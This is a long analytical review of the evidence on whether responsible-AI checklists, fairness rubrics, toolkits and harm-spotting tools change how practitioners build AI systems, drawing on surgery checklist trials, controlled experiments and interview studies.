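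Ruster and Davis (2025), in *The Gaps that Never Were*, object to describing the problem as a gap between principles and practice. They note that researchers have built many toolkits and frameworks to bridge this gap, yet the problem persists. *Responsible AI Practices* (2025) attributes this to barriers spread throughout organisations and the wider system. Technical tools address only part of that system, so a better form, for example, doesn't help an engineer who has no time to fill it in.

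### Whether the score measures the right thing

A company could take a rubric seriously and still not improve its product if the score measures something else. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, explain this using construct validity, a concept from the social sciences. One of their examples is software that American health systems use to choose patients for extra care, which is meant for those with the greatest needs. Developers could not observe need directly, so they predicted each patient's future costs instead. But Black patients had less access to care than white patients with similar needs, so their care had cost less. In one such model, only 18% of the patients selected were Black, and more accurate cost predictions would not have fixed this.

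Jacobs and Wallach distinguish validity from reliability, which is whether similar inputs give similar results. A New York teacher with 26 years of experience scored 6 out of 100 on a statistical measure of teaching effectiveness and 96 the following year. Teaching rarely changes that much in a year, so the measure was probably unreliable. A score can also be reliable but invalid. Counting the pages in a system's documentation would give the same result every time but would be a poor measure of whether the system is fair.

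Validity is a matter of degree, and Jacobs and Wallach describe several ways to test it. For a fairness rubric, these include checking whether the items cover everything fairness means in that context and nothing else, whether the score agrees with other measures that people have good reason to trust, and whether it predicts things outside the rubric. If disabled applicants won just as many appeals against systems with high fairness scores as against systems with low ones, that would be evidence against the score's validity. Jacobs and Wallach also argue that many disputes over mathematical definitions of fairness are really about values, and that putting them in mathematical form makes them harder for the people affected to follow.

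Rismani, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible AI measures dataset for ethics evaluation of AI systems*, show that the field is far from passing such tests. They collected 791 measures from 257 computing papers published between 2011 and 2023 and sorted them under 11 ethical principles. Nearly half the measures concerned fairness, and about 90% concerned fairness, transparency, privacy or trust. Very few covered principles such as dignity and responsibility.

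*Measuring What Matters*, a companion analysis by Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2025), found that only 26.9% of the measures came with an explicit criterion for interpreting the result. Few of those papers discussed what threshold would be appropriate. Practitioners often fall back on rules of thumb, such as requiring a disadvantaged group's selection rate to be at least 80% of the most advantaged group's. Without an agreed threshold, one team can fix a gap in error rates that another would call acceptable.

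Most of the measures also assessed the model or its output in isolation. Rismani and colleagues found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component to a harm that users experienced. A measure can still be useful without being traced to a particular harm, but somebody has to have established that what it detects is linked to that kind of harm. The dataset stops in 2023 and covers only computing research, so it leaves out newer tests and measures from other fields.

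Jacobs and Wallach set aside inter-rater agreement because it matters less when a formula produces the score. Ethics rubrics usually rely on people's judgement, so it matters a great deal for them. The raw percentage of matching scores can be misleading. Suppose two scorers each pass 90 of 100 systems. If they handed out their passes at random, they would still agree on about 82 systems (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). If they actually agree on 85, they have done only slightly better than chance. Cohen's kappa, a common statistic, corrects for this:

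(0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.17

A kappa of 0 means scorers agree no more than they would by chance, and 1 means they agree perfectly. When agreement is low, a company can raise its score by finding a more generous scorer, and researchers struggle to tell whether a tool improved anything. The same difficulty affected an experiment on Farsight, a tool that shows people building AI applications what harms those applications might cause.

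### When good rubrics disagree

Two scorers can also disagree because they use different rubrics, even when neither rubric is bad. Suppose two vendors' CV-screening software is used on the same pool of 100 men, 60 of them qualified, and 100 women, 40 of them qualified. Each vendor's software shortlists 60 people, all of them qualified.

| | Vendor A | Vendor B |
|---|---|---|
| Men shortlisted | 30 | 36 |
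| Women shortlisted | 30 | 24 |
| Women's selection rate as a share of men's | 100% | 67% |
| Qualified men shortlisted | 50% | 60% |
| Qualified women shortlisted | 75% | 60% |

Vendor A ranks first under a rubric that compares selection rates, while Vendor B ranks first under one that compares qualified applicants' chances of being selected. There are respectable arguments for both rubrics, and each vendor can truthfully advertise that it ranked first for fairness.

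Investors have faced conflicting ESG ratings, which score companies on their environmental, social and governance record, for years. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared the ratings of six agencies. The correlations between pairs of agencies ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, where 1 would mean that two agencies' scores rise and fall exactly together. Credit ratings from the main agencies correlate at more than 0.9.

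They then traced the disagreement to three sources. Differences in measurement, such as judging a firm's labour practices by staff turnover or by the number of lawsuits, accounted for 56%. Differences in scope, meaning which topics an agency includes, accounted for 38%, and differences in weights for only 6%. Weights can change a verdict, as they did for the benefits software, but these agencies would still have disagreed widely even with the same weights.

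The study also found a rater effect, in which a firm that scored well with an agency in one category tended to score well with the same agency in others. This suggests that an overall impression of the firm influenced the individual scores, a problem that more detailed rubrics might not fix.

Disagreement between raters on this scale weakens the argument that comparing companies will push them to improve. A firm with one good rating and one bad one can publicise the good one, and a firm that wants to improve gets conflicting advice about what to fix. Credit ratings can eventually be checked against whether borrowers repay or default, but no comparable event settles whether a company was ethical.

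### The evidence from surgery

Advocates of AI checklists often cite evidence from surgery. The World Health Organization's surgical checklist has 19 items, including confirming the patient's identity, giving antibiotics in time and counting the sponges. The team goes through the checklist aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the room.

*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Alex Haynes and colleagues, 2009) compared 3,733 patients before the checklist with 3,955 after it, at eight hospitals in eight countries, including the United States, India and Tanzania. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (David Urbach and colleagues, 2014) made a similar comparison at 101 hospitals, with more than 200,000 operations, after the province began requiring hospitals to report publicly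 on their use of checklists.

| | Eight hospitals, 2009 | Ontario, 2014 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths before | 1.5% | 0.71% |
| Deaths after | 0.8% | 0.65% |
| Complications before | 11.0% | 3.86% |
| Complications after | 7.0% | 3.82% |

Both improvements in the 2009 study were statistically significant, but neither change in Ontario was. The checklist may still have reduced deaths in Ontario, because the margin of error included a fall of about a fifth in the odds of death. It ruled out a fall anywhere near the halving in the earlier study.

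One explanation is that the two groups of hospitals used the checklist differently. The eight hospitals had chosen to take part, and local teams trained the staff and introduced the list with the researchers' support. Ontario's hospitals reported almost universal use, but the Ontario researchers did not watch operations to check. In an editorial published with the Ontario study, the surgeon Lucian Leape argued that many teams had probably not really used the list, which would be decoupling. However, supporters of checklists could blame any disappointing result on poor use.

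Ontario's patients were also already less likely to die, which left less room for improvement. In the richer half of the 2009 hospitals, deaths fell only from 0.9% to 0.6%, which was not significant. But complications there did fall significantly, so the lower death rate can't be the whole explanation. The 2009 study also had data collectors follow patients to count complications, while the Ontario study used administrative records, which miss many of them.

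The 2009 study may also have overstated the benefit. It had no comparison hospitals, and staff knew that researchers were watching them. The share of patients who received all six tracked safety steps rose from 34% to 57%, a large change but perhaps not large enough to halve the death rate. A Norwegian trial by Arvid Haugen and colleagues (2015) dealt with part of this problem by introducing the checklist to different surgical departments in random order. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%, while the fall in deaths from 1.6% to 1.0% was not statistically significant. Together, the studies suggest that a surgical checklist can prevent complications when a hospital introduces it with care, but that a government can't count on the same result from requiring everyone to use one.

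Changing behaviour is harder with an AI checklist than with the surgical one. Most items on the surgical list are quick actions that surgeons already agree on, and the results show up within weeks. An item about unfair bias may require months of work on a problem that each team defines in its own way, and the harm may fall on people the team never hears from. AI researchers have also done far less to find out whether their tools work. Berman and colleagues examined 37 publications that evaluated 27 responsible AI tools, and found mostly small usability studies in laboratory settings. Most did not consider whether the tool changed how people developed AI.

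## Controlled experiments on engineers and designers

Controlled experiments are rare in research on responsible AI, but a few researchers have given an ethics tool to some practitioners and withheld it from others. Most measured what participants noticed, and some measured what participants said they would do. In an experiment that began in 2019, researchers also tested the models the engineers built.

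### Documents and tools for spotting harms

A datasheet is a document that accompanies a dataset and describes why the data was collected, what it contains, how it was collected and cleaned, and what it is suitable for. *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (Boyd, 2020) tested whether datasheets help engineers spot ethical problems. Engineers thought aloud while working with unfamiliar facial recognition data, some with a datasheet and some without. Those with a datasheet noticed ethical issues earlier and more often.

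Boyd distinguishes noticing a problem from understanding its details and from judging what to do about it. Engineers also relied heavily on the datasheet for the details, likely in part because it contains facts that aren't visible in the data. An engineer looking at 10,000 photographs of faces can't tell whether the people in them gave consent, but can find out from the datasheet if the people who collected the data filled it in fully and honestly.

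Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2024) tested Farsight, a tool for people who build applications by writing prompts, which are instructions for a language model. In early interviews with ten such people, none of the six without expertise in responsible AI said they usually considered possible harms while writing a prompt. Farsight displays news reports about AI incidents related to the prompt. It also uses a language model to suggest who might use the application, whom it might affect and how it might harm them. In the full version, users can expand and edit these suggestions in a diagram. A simpler version, Farsight Lite, has only a warning symbol and a sidebar.

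The researchers compared both versions against a written guide that combined Microsoft's questions for anticipating harms with a published list of 20 categories of harm. Of everything tested in these experiments, the guide is the closest to an ordinary checklist.

The participants were 42 Google employees, half of them software engineers. Wang and colleagues assigned 14 to each tool at random, with some allowance for how much time each person had. Each participant first spent up to ten minutes listing, without help, the harms that an email summariser might cause. They then used their assigned tool to examine a classifier for toxic text. Finally, they listed the harms of an article summariser, again without help. Wang and colleagues compared the two lists to measure what participants had learned.

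Participants named an average of 2.42 more harms after using Farsight than before, and 3.00 more after using Farsight Lite. Those who used the written guide named 0.14 fewer. The researchers tested whether each change differed from zero, but did not test the tools against each other. Within the Farsight groups, the standard deviation of individual changes was only about two harms. If the guide group varied by a similar amount, the gap of more than two and a half harms between the guide and either version of Farsight is unlikely to be chance. The difference between the two versions could easily be chance, so there is no sign that the diagram added anything.

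Three participants named noticeably fewer harms after using the written guide. The researchers suspect it had tired them out, which may explain why it did badly. Before using the tools, most participants started by thinking about technical failures. With all three tools, including the guide, more of them started by thinking about who would use the product and for what.

Naming more harms is useful only if some of the additional ones matter. Seven raters, including four of the paper's authors, scored the 989 harms for likelihood and severity, with three raters per harm. They did not know which tool a participant had used. The average scores did not change significantly with any tool, but this is weak evidence that the additional harms were as serious as the earlier ones, because the raters agreed barely more often than chance (kappa was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity). Ratings this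 inconsistent could have hidden a real rise or fall in quality.

Participants also wrote the final list within minutes of using the tool, so the experiment didn't test whether the effect lasted until their next project. They had no opportunity to change a product, and the 2024 version of Farsight had no features for fixing the harms it displayed.

### Practitioners who think ethics doesn't apply to them

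People who volunteer for a study of AI ethics are probably more interested in it than their colleagues, and this difference could matter a lot. In 2023, Nahar, Yang and colleagues spent about 22 hours observing a technology organisation for *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025). Its data scientists largely ignored the templates, training and personal coaching on responsible AI that a governance team provided.

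One data scientist skipped the fairness and validation sections of a design template. One team completed its assessment templates after the work was finished, solely to show clients that it had complied. When the researchers asked about possible concerns, another data scientist immediately said the project had none. This is the kind of decoupling that Meyer and Rowan described, although here the data scientists were responsible for it and the governance team was sincere. The evidence comes from one organisation, and the researchers relied on written notes because they were not allowed to record.

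Nahar and colleagues suspected that news coverage was part of the problem. The data scientists had heard many stories about racial and gender bias and seemed to assume that a project involving neither was safe. The researchers therefore built a system that uses a language model to invent "sticky stories", which describe harm from a practitioner's own product and are designed to be concrete, severe and surprising. In one, a maintenance model learns that hardly anyone uses a building's accessible lift, so it keeps postponing the repairs until the lift breaks down and traps a disabled employee for hours.

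The researchers tested the stories on 29 practitioners. To avoid attracting only enthusiasts, they advertised a study about evaluating machine learning in general and screened out applicants with a strong interest in responsible AI. Each participant worked on two sections of Microsoft's impact assessment template, using a project of their own. Everyone completed the first section without any stories. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned participants to see either two sticky stories or two ordinary AI-written stories of about the same length.

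| Average per participant | Ordinary stories | Sticky stories |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes on first section (no stories) | 7.5 | 5.4 |
| Minutes on second section (with stories) | 8.3 | 16.6 |
| Harms named in first section | 1.46 | 1.31 |
| Harms named in second section | 1.31 | 2.31 |
| New categories of harm in second section | 0.31 | 1.38 |

People who saw sticky stories tripled their time from the first section to the second, but this overstates the effect, because they had been faster than the other group on the first section, before anyone had seen a story, by a statistically significant margin. Comparing the groups on the second section alone is safer. There, the sticky-story group spent twice as long as the other group and named one more harm per person. The difference in time remained large after the researchers adjusted for each person's time on the first section. Some of the extra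 time went on reading, since participants could ask for up to three more stories. One participant spent 31 minutes on five stories.

A bigger concern is that sticky stories may not direct attention to the right harms. The system generates many stories and keeps the most severe, so dull but common problems are unlikely to appear. An automated check classified 89% of the sticky stories as relevant to the product, compared with 98% of the ordinary ones. One participant called a story possible but very implausible, though they later conceded that their own coding tool might favour programs written by English speakers. Nobody rated the likelihood of the harms participants named, so the experiment shows that people thought about a wider range of harms, but not that they found the important ones.

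Five participants were already promoting responsible AI at work, and the type of story made little visible difference to them. Five people are too few to prove anything, but the result fits the researchers' view that we may learn little about everyone else by testing a tool on enthusiasts.

Two months later, Nahar and colleagues emailed 25 of the participants to ask what they had done since, and nine replied. The six from the sticky-story group described changes such as recruiting a wider range of people for data collection and setting stricter standards for labelling. The three from the other group reported little or no change. These were real decisions, so they are more interesting than anything measured during the session. But people who had made a change were probably more likely to reply, and nobody checked the products.

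### Teams with an AI assistant

Companies usually want a team to complete an impact assessment. For *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (2026), Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia ran ten workshops with 54 people in Britain in summer 2025. Each team listed benefits, risks and mitigations for an imaginary product. Six teams considered a chatbot companion that offers emotional support, and four considered a system for monitoring kidney patients and allocating transplants. Half the teams had an AI assistant, based on GPT-4.1, that could give hints, refine and group ideas, and look up real incidents.

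For the chatbot, teams with the assistant produced 242 ideas and teams without it produced 163. Expert raters from outside the research team also judged the assisted teams' ideas more plausible and their mitigations more effective. But about half of the additional ideas were benefits. The assisted teams listed 96 risks and the others 80, a smaller improvement than the total suggests.

The assistant helped less with the kidney system. Assisted teams listed 46 risks and the others 42, and most quality ratings were about the same. The assisted teams' risks were more specific to the product, and raters judged their mitigations slightly more effective, at 3.85 out of 5 compared with 3.68. The researchers suggest that AI is less useful where a task needs deep expertise. This may already be out of date, because newer models have far more medical knowledge than GPT-4.1.

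The raters agreed fairly well, so the quality scores are more informative than those in the Farsight experiment. The main weakness is the small number of teams. The researchers also varied the brainstorming method, which left one team for each combination of product, method and assistance, so a single talented team could account for much of a difference between conditions, however many ideas the raters scored. The participants came from several organisations and included students, so they had no shared history, manager or launch date.

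Govers and colleagues also found that people in the assisted chatbot teams were less anxious about the product and more comfortable recommending it to a friend or relative (2.74 out of 5, compared with 1.97 in the unassisted teams). Yet the chatbot was the same in both conditions, and nobody had implemented any of the mitigations. An assessment tool that makes a team feel better about an unchanged product could do harm if the team then launches it less cautiously. One participant also noticed that team members became less critical of the assistant's suggestions under time pressure.

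### What people say they would do

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body, publishes a code of ethics to help people decide what to do once they notice a problem. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested the code on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018).

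Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as its lead developer. They read 11 scenarios on subjects such as collecting user data, being honest with customers and taking company code home. For each scenario, they picked one of two actions or said they were unsure. About half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was built on the ACM code and saw a short version of it, with a link to the full text. The rest read only that the company had strong ethical standards.

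The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 scenarios, for students or professionals. One scenario resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company programmed diesel cars to pollute less whenever they detected a test. Among professionals, 21 of the 49 who saw the code (43%) were willing to write the cheating software, compared with 21 of the 56 who didn't see it (38%).

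This is weaker evidence than it may seem. For the professionals in that scenario, the margin of error runs from a fall of about 13 percentage points to a rise of about 24, so the study could have missed a worthwhile benefit from the code. The comparison group had also read that the company cared about ethics, which may have influenced their answers. Some similar experiments in other fields found that people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code, while others found no effect. McNamara and colleagues confirmed that nearly all the students had either opened the full code or spent at least thirty seconds on the briefing page, but thirty seconds is not long to absorb a code of ethics. Unlike a checklist, a code contains no questions about the particular product.

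After the scenarios, participants could mention any news stories they had recognised. None of the 19 students who mentioned Volkswagen had been willing to write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44 (27%). The researchers suggest that developers may decide differently if they can connect their work to a well-known scandal, which is similar to the idea behind the sticky stories.

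But knowledge of the Volkswagen scandal was not randomly assigned, and students who follow the news may be more careful anyway. Only one of the 105 professionals mentioned the scandal, though it had cost the company about $30 billion and surely more than one of them had heard of it. The question may therefore have measured who took the time to write an answer.

An ethical argument can also change a decision for the worse. In *The Managerial Effects of Algorithmic Fairness Activism*, Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and Matz (2020) asked about 500 American adults with management experience whether a company should adopt AI for hiring or lending. The software treated men and women unequally, but less so than the human process it would replace. Before one of the decisions, a random third of the participants read an article arguing that bias in AI is unavoidable, another third read one arguing that algorithms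 can be less biased than people, and the rest read nothing.

The first article lowered recommendations to adopt the software by 0.28 standard deviations, enough to move an average participant down to about the 39th percentile. The second raised them by 0.19 standard deviations. Managers who read that bias was unavoidable also expected more lawsuits. Concern about fairness had led them towards the less fair option. These were survey answers about invented companies, but they suggest that a rubric should cover how a system compares with whatever it would replace, as well as whether it is biased.

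### Testing the models that engineers built

*Biased Programmers?* (Cowgill, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2020) measured the behaviour of finished models. The participants were about 400 engineers, most taking a machine learning course at a large research university and the rest freelancers. Each built a model to predict people's maths ability from the kind of information found in a job application. The researchers then used the models to predict the scores of the same 20,000 people, producing 8.2 million predictions in total, which they could compare with real test results. They also gave the models pairs of applicants who were identical except for gender.

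The plan that Cowgill and Dell'Acqua (2019) registered for the experiment, under the same main title, divided the engineers at random into four groups.

| Group | Training data | Additional help |
|---|---|---|
| Better data | Representative of the population | None |
| Control | Skewed against women | None |
| Reminder | Skewed against women | A note that the data may be biased |
| Guidance | Skewed against women | The same note, and a plain-language paper on correcting the data |

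The skewed data resembled what a company might already have. The people in it fitted stereotypes about who is good at maths, so a model trained on it would underestimate women's ability.

Better data helped, and the researchers concluded that biased data was the main cause of biased predictions. About a third of the benefit came from the engineers' behavior, because those with better data worked longer and responded more to rewards. The researchers had varied the rewards at random, for example by offering some students more extra credit for the same improvement. They argue that people are willing to work longer with good data because each hour achieves more.

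The reminder made the models more accurate, but mainly by reducing variance. In statistics, bias is error that leans consistently in one direction, and variance is scatter. Suppose a woman would score 60 on the maths test, and four engineers' models predict 40, 50, 50 and 60. The average prediction is 50, so the bias is 10 points. The average squared error combines the two:

Average squared error = bias² + variance = 100 + 50 = 150

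Now suppose a reminder makes the engineers more careful, and all four models predict 50. The variance falls to zero and the average squared error falls from 150 to 100. The models are more accurate, but they still underestimate the woman by 10 points.

A reminder could plausibly work this way by prompting engineers to check their models more thoroughly, which would remove some of the wildest predictions. But it doesn't tell them how to correct for the people missing from the data. In their study of managers, Cowgill and colleagues cite this experiment as evidence that reminders are among the most effective ways to get engineers to improve fairness. That claim is hard to reconcile with an improvement that came mostly from lower variance.

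The guidance paper explained how to correct the data. One common method is to give more weight to underrepresented groups. For example, if women with science degrees make up 5% of the population but only 1% of the sample, each of them counts five times. Engineers who understood the guidance reduced bias, but most didn't follow it, and the guidance group as a whole built worse models than the group that got only the reminder.

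The success of those who followed the guidance may partly reflect their skill, since better programmers were probably more likely to understand it. The fair comparison is between the two whole groups, which the researchers had formed at random. In that comparison, adding good technical advice to a reminder made the models worse on average. Cowgill and Dell'Acqua had anticipated that programmers might misunderstand the advice, ignore it or apply it incorrectly. The four-page paper gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so readers can't tell whether any of the differences would matter to an employer.

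The researchers also found no evidence that women, members of ethnic minorities or people with low scores on a test of implicit gender bias wrote fairer code than other engineers. But two men's models tended to make the same mistakes, so averaging a man's model with a woman's gave better predictions than averaging two men's. This supports mixed teams on grounds of accuracy, though it doesn't show that hiring more women would by itself make a model treat women fairly.

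Grades and prizes depended on accuracy for a representative population, so students who corrected the data stood to gain. In a company that tests its hiring model only on its own past hires, the same correction may look like a loss of accuracy. In other ways, the students had a harder task than engineers in a company. They had an average of 1.2 years of work experience and no colleagues whose job was to check for bias. They also took part before AI systems could write this kind of code on request. An engineer today could have the correction written in minutes, though they would still have to decide to ask for it.

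### From noticing a problem to fixing it

The experiments reach different levels of outcome.

| Experiment | What participants received | Highest level observed | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boyd | Datasheet | What people notice | Engineers noticed issues earlier and more often |
| Wang and colleagues | Farsight or a written guide | What people notice | More harms named after Farsight, no gain from the guide |
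| Nahar and colleagues | Sticky or ordinary stories | What people notice, and decisions that nine people reported | One more harm each with sticky stories |
| Govers and colleagues | AI assistant for teams | What people notice and propose | More ideas, with better quality mainly for the chatbot |
| McNamara and colleagues | Code of ethics | Hypothetical decisions | No detectable effect |
| Cowgill and colleagues (managers) | Articles about AI bias | Hypothetical decisions | Adoption rose or fell with the argument |
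| Cowgill and colleagues (engineers) | Better data, reminder or guidance | How the system behaves | Better data reduced bias, the reminder mostly reduced variance |

The experiment on engineers is a reason for caution about Farsight and the sticky stories, which are meant to make people aware of possible harms. The researchers told everyone in the reminder group at the start that the data might be biased, but this did little to reduce the bias in their models. If the same is true of other harms, a tool that helps people name two or three more of them may have almost no effect on the product.

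However, the engineers were doing homework, so they couldn't collect new data, narrow the product's purpose or refuse to build it. A team that spots a harm early in a real project can do any of these. Better data made the clearest difference in the experiment, so awareness might have more effect in a company where it leads someone to pay for better data.

Researchers also have practical reasons for measuring only what people notice. Cowgill and colleagues could measure bias because they knew everyone's real maths score. An article summariser or a chatbot companion has no correct answers to compare against, so researchers would have to agree on what counts as a harm before testing the finished product. The Farsight raters could barely agree on which harms were serious.

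None of these researchers tested a scored ethics rubric or made a product's release depend on passing one. That would be difficult in a one-hour session because it would require a real deadline and managers who could overrule the engineer.

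## What practitioners say and do at work

Engineers in companies work with launch dates and managers, which the experiments left out. Researchers have studied these engineers mostly by asking them about their work. Deng and colleagues combined the results of 161 such studies and found that companies use ethics checklists, documentation and fairness tests more routinely than they did before 2023, but still tend to put shipping a product first when the two conflict.

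### The 161 studies

Deng and colleagues looked for peer-reviewed papers in which researchers studied industry practitioners directly. They began with 45 papers they already knew, searched computing and other databases, and followed citations until they found no new ones. The search ended in August 2025. The earliest paper dates from 2019, and two-thirds are from 2023 or later.

Most of the papers used interviews, with an average of 27 people per paper. Only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers question people while they work, so nearly all the evidence is what people said. The evidence is also mostly Western, as only nine papers included participants from Asia.

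All nine reviewers had published studies of the kind they were reviewing, and two had helped design the *AI Fairness Checklist*, so they know the field well but were partly summarising their own work.

### What has become routine since 2023

The review compares older and newer papers on several practices, including the use of fairness toolkits, software libraries for measuring and improving a model's fairness.

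| Practice | Papers up to 2022 | Papers from 2023 on |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness testing | Many participants had never done any, and others did it by chance or after a public complaint | Some companies have in-house procedures, and some teams consider bias while still defining the problem |
| Documentation | Often missing or piecemeal | More standardised, and part of some employees' performance targets |
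| Checklists | Rarely part of daily work | Some teams adapt them and build them into their existing tools |
| Fairness toolkits | Many participants had never used one | Some teams use them regularly to check products |

Companies have also created jobs for this work, such as AI ethics specialist and responsible AI engineer. In earlier studies, people who cared enough to volunteer had usually done it.

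Some of this evidence is more limited than the table suggests. For checklists, Deng and colleagues rely on *Tinker, Tailor, Configure, Customize* (Madaio, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which is based on interviews with 13 practitioners about adapting the *AI Fairness Checklist*. Only three had already used it, and a fourth had used Deon. The others mostly described how they would adapt it. For fairness testing, one of the main newer studies is based on interviews with fairness specialists, who are the most likely to have a procedure for it.

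### Losing to the launch date

More than 120 of the 161 papers report that companies often put other AI development ahead of responsible AI. Researchers heard this in 2019 and still heard it in 2025. Practitioners described understaffed teams and deadlines set by model developers or product teams, which left time for only a superficial check for bias. Many also met resistance from leaders when their work would cost money or delay a launch. Start-ups were least able to prioritize responsible AI because they were trying to survive.

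The figure of 120 is the number of papers, not companies, so one large firm can account for 20 of them if 20 research teams interview people there. The complaint is still hard to dismiss, because so many researchers heard it from people in different jobs and countries.

The 48 practitioners who worked with Madaio and colleagues on the 2020 checklist said that most fairness work at their companies had no formal process. Colleagues who happened to sit near each other would notice a problem and discuss it. One participant said that competitors released something every week, and a company that spent three years on a product would fail. Another said there was no point in the process where anyone was supposed to object, so objecting meant being the "annoying squeaky wheel". Some wanted to push harder on fairness but feared it would hurt their careers.

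Many participants thought a checklist would help with this. Several compared it to the "big red button" in software security, which lets an employee stop a release without being labelled a troublemaker. One participant described a precedent in accessibility, the work of making software usable for disabled people, where a checklist had come to affect launches. The participant recalled that teams had at first shipped products despite accessibility problems, but now definitely held them back.

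Participants also worried about box-ticking. One said that any item requiring a certain number of things would be easy to game. Madaio and colleagues therefore left out numerical thresholds and asked teams to define their own fairness criteria. This makes the checklist harder to game, but an engineer who wants to stop a project can't point to a failed item if the team has set itself a lenient standard.

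Consulting the people a system affects and monitoring fairness after launch seemed especially difficult to carry out. Most teams lacked money or methods for the consultation. After launch, teams typically tracked revenue, speed and user numbers but not fairness, even if they had tested for it beforehand. The researchers kept both items in the checklist and planned to try it with working teams later, so their study shows only what practitioners expected from a checklist.

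### Ethics staff without authority

Companies can hire ethics specialists without giving anyone the power to stop a launch. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies. Engineers and product managers were usually friendly and said they wanted to help. But the ethics staff had little formal authority or budget, so they had to persuade each team to act on their recommendations.

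Three features of their companies made this difficult. Power centred on product launches, so a recommendation that might delay one was unlikely to be adopted. Companies also rewarded measurable results, such as a 2% rise in sales from a new feature, and ethics specialists can't easily count the harms they prevent. Finally, companies reorganised their teams so often that staff kept losing the contacts they relied on. A specialist might spend months winning over a manager who then moved to another product.

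Raising a concern therefore became a personal risk, and Ali and colleagues found that this was especially damaging for people from marginalised backgrounds. Fairness work is often meant to protect these people, and they may notice problems their colleagues miss.

Persuasion can also fail after a formal audit. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that were never implemented. The figure includes any auditor with at least one such recommendation, so the share of all recommendations that organisations ignored could be much lower.

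### The work of adapting a checklist

A general checklist has to cover everything from medical software to social networks, so each team must adapt it. In their 2024 study, Madaio and colleagues asked participants to adapt one while thinking aloud in an interview of about an hour. Participants added items about the laws in their field, such as American rules on health data, and considered who would do each task and when.

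The hardest part was turning a checklist question into a task a colleague could do. One participant loved an item about whom the system would give power to or take power from, but expected the team to ask, "Well, what do I do about that?" For the invented benefits software, one such task might be to find out how many wrongly flagged applicants fall behind on rent while they wait. Somebody has to think of that task, get access to the data and find the time. Participants' employers seldom recognised this as work, so a plan that allows an hour for filling in the checklist may leave out most of the effort.

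Some participants wanted to add the fairness questions to an existing privacy review, because their colleagues were tired of reviews. Combining the two makes adoption easier, but the fairness questions may get less attention than the privacy ones.

Adapting the checklist together also seems to have helped one team make and remember a technical decision. The participant who had used Deon described discussing it with the whole team at the start of a project. They agreed to include data on race or gender because they couldn't measure unequal effects without it. When someone later asked why a model included that data, the team could refer back to the discussion.

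Participants were much less sure who should decide whether an item was complete, or whether a bad result should stop the project. One wanted an adviser with enough training and seniority to say no. Another feared that if a compliance officer made the checklist compulsory, people would treat it as "busywork". Both concerns are reasonable, since a voluntary checklist depends on good faith and people may answer a compulsory one without thinking about the questions.

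### Toolkits and box-ticking

Fairness toolkits test the model itself, so they may seem less open to box-ticking. In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) examined how 30 practitioners used two of them, Fairlearn and AIF360. The researchers asked participants how they would approach a model-building task. Participants who didn't know the toolkits then had a tutorial on one and did a second task. The researchers compared these participants before and after the tutorial, and with experienced users.

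The toolkits made participants more aware of fairness measures and more likely to use them, but had no effect on whether they considered wider harms. A toolkit can show that benefits software wrongly flags disabled applicants more often than others, but not that it is wrong to make anyone wait weeks for money because of a fraud score. Practitioners could also come to treat calculating fairness measures as the whole job and stop considering harms that the measures leave out.

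Deng and colleagues describe one form this took, in which practitioners ran every fairness measure in the toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to justify the model. This makes a good result easy to find. Suppose a biased model has a 30% chance of passing each of five tests. If the tests were independent, its chance of passing at least one would be:

1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83, or 83%

Real fairness measures overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but a team that chooses its measure after seeing the results can still make a poor model look fair.

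The toolkit's effect is hard to isolate in this study. The newcomers had also received a tutorial and some practice, either of which could have made them think more about fairness. The experienced users may have started using toolkits because they already cared about fairness. Balayn and colleagues concluded that training, personal background and employers' incentives also shaped what people did with the software. If so, two companies could get quite different results from the same toolkit.

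### What evaluations of the tools ask

Few developers of these tools try to find out whether the tools change products. Of the 37 publications that Berman and colleagues examined, only four directly discussed whether a tool was effective. Two of these reported on what they called "initial effectiveness", one from a classroom and the other from a series of pilot workshops.

In a typical evaluation, one person used the tool on a public dataset. Evaluators often found participants through their own contacts, and some recruited only inside the large technology firm where they worked. In one study, participants played a team's decision-maker and reviewed a colleague's analysis in a notebook. No actual colleagues took part, so nobody could disagree with the participants or deny them time.

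Evaluators also tended to ask whether a tool fit how practitioners already worked. Busy people will ignore a tool that doesn't, but many of these tools exist because their designers think usual practice is inadequate. A fairness form that makes a team stop and collect better data might do more good than one that takes five minutes and never delays a launch, but it would score worse for convenience.

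Berman and colleagues narrowed a list of 243 tools to 27 and aimed for variety, so four out of 37 is not an estimate for the whole field. They also searched in late 2022, before most of the growth that Deng and colleagues report. But the 2026 review still called for researchers to test tools under real working conditions, which suggests that evaluation still lags behind adoption.

### Who talks to researchers

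Interviews are the best source for some of these questions. A project file might show that a team skipped a fairness test, but not that an engineer wanted to run it and feared the manager's reaction. People have little reason to invent embarrassing facts about their own work, so an engineer who admits never testing for bias is probably telling the truth. Claims that make the speaker or the company look good warrant more caution.

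These studies' findings depend heavily on who agrees to take part. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews. Many declined, some because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers, and four of those who took part refused to be recorded. Balayn and colleagues did not pay their participants, who typically joined to learn about algorithmic harms or to help science. Both checklist studies relied partly on participants to pass the invitation to people they knew.

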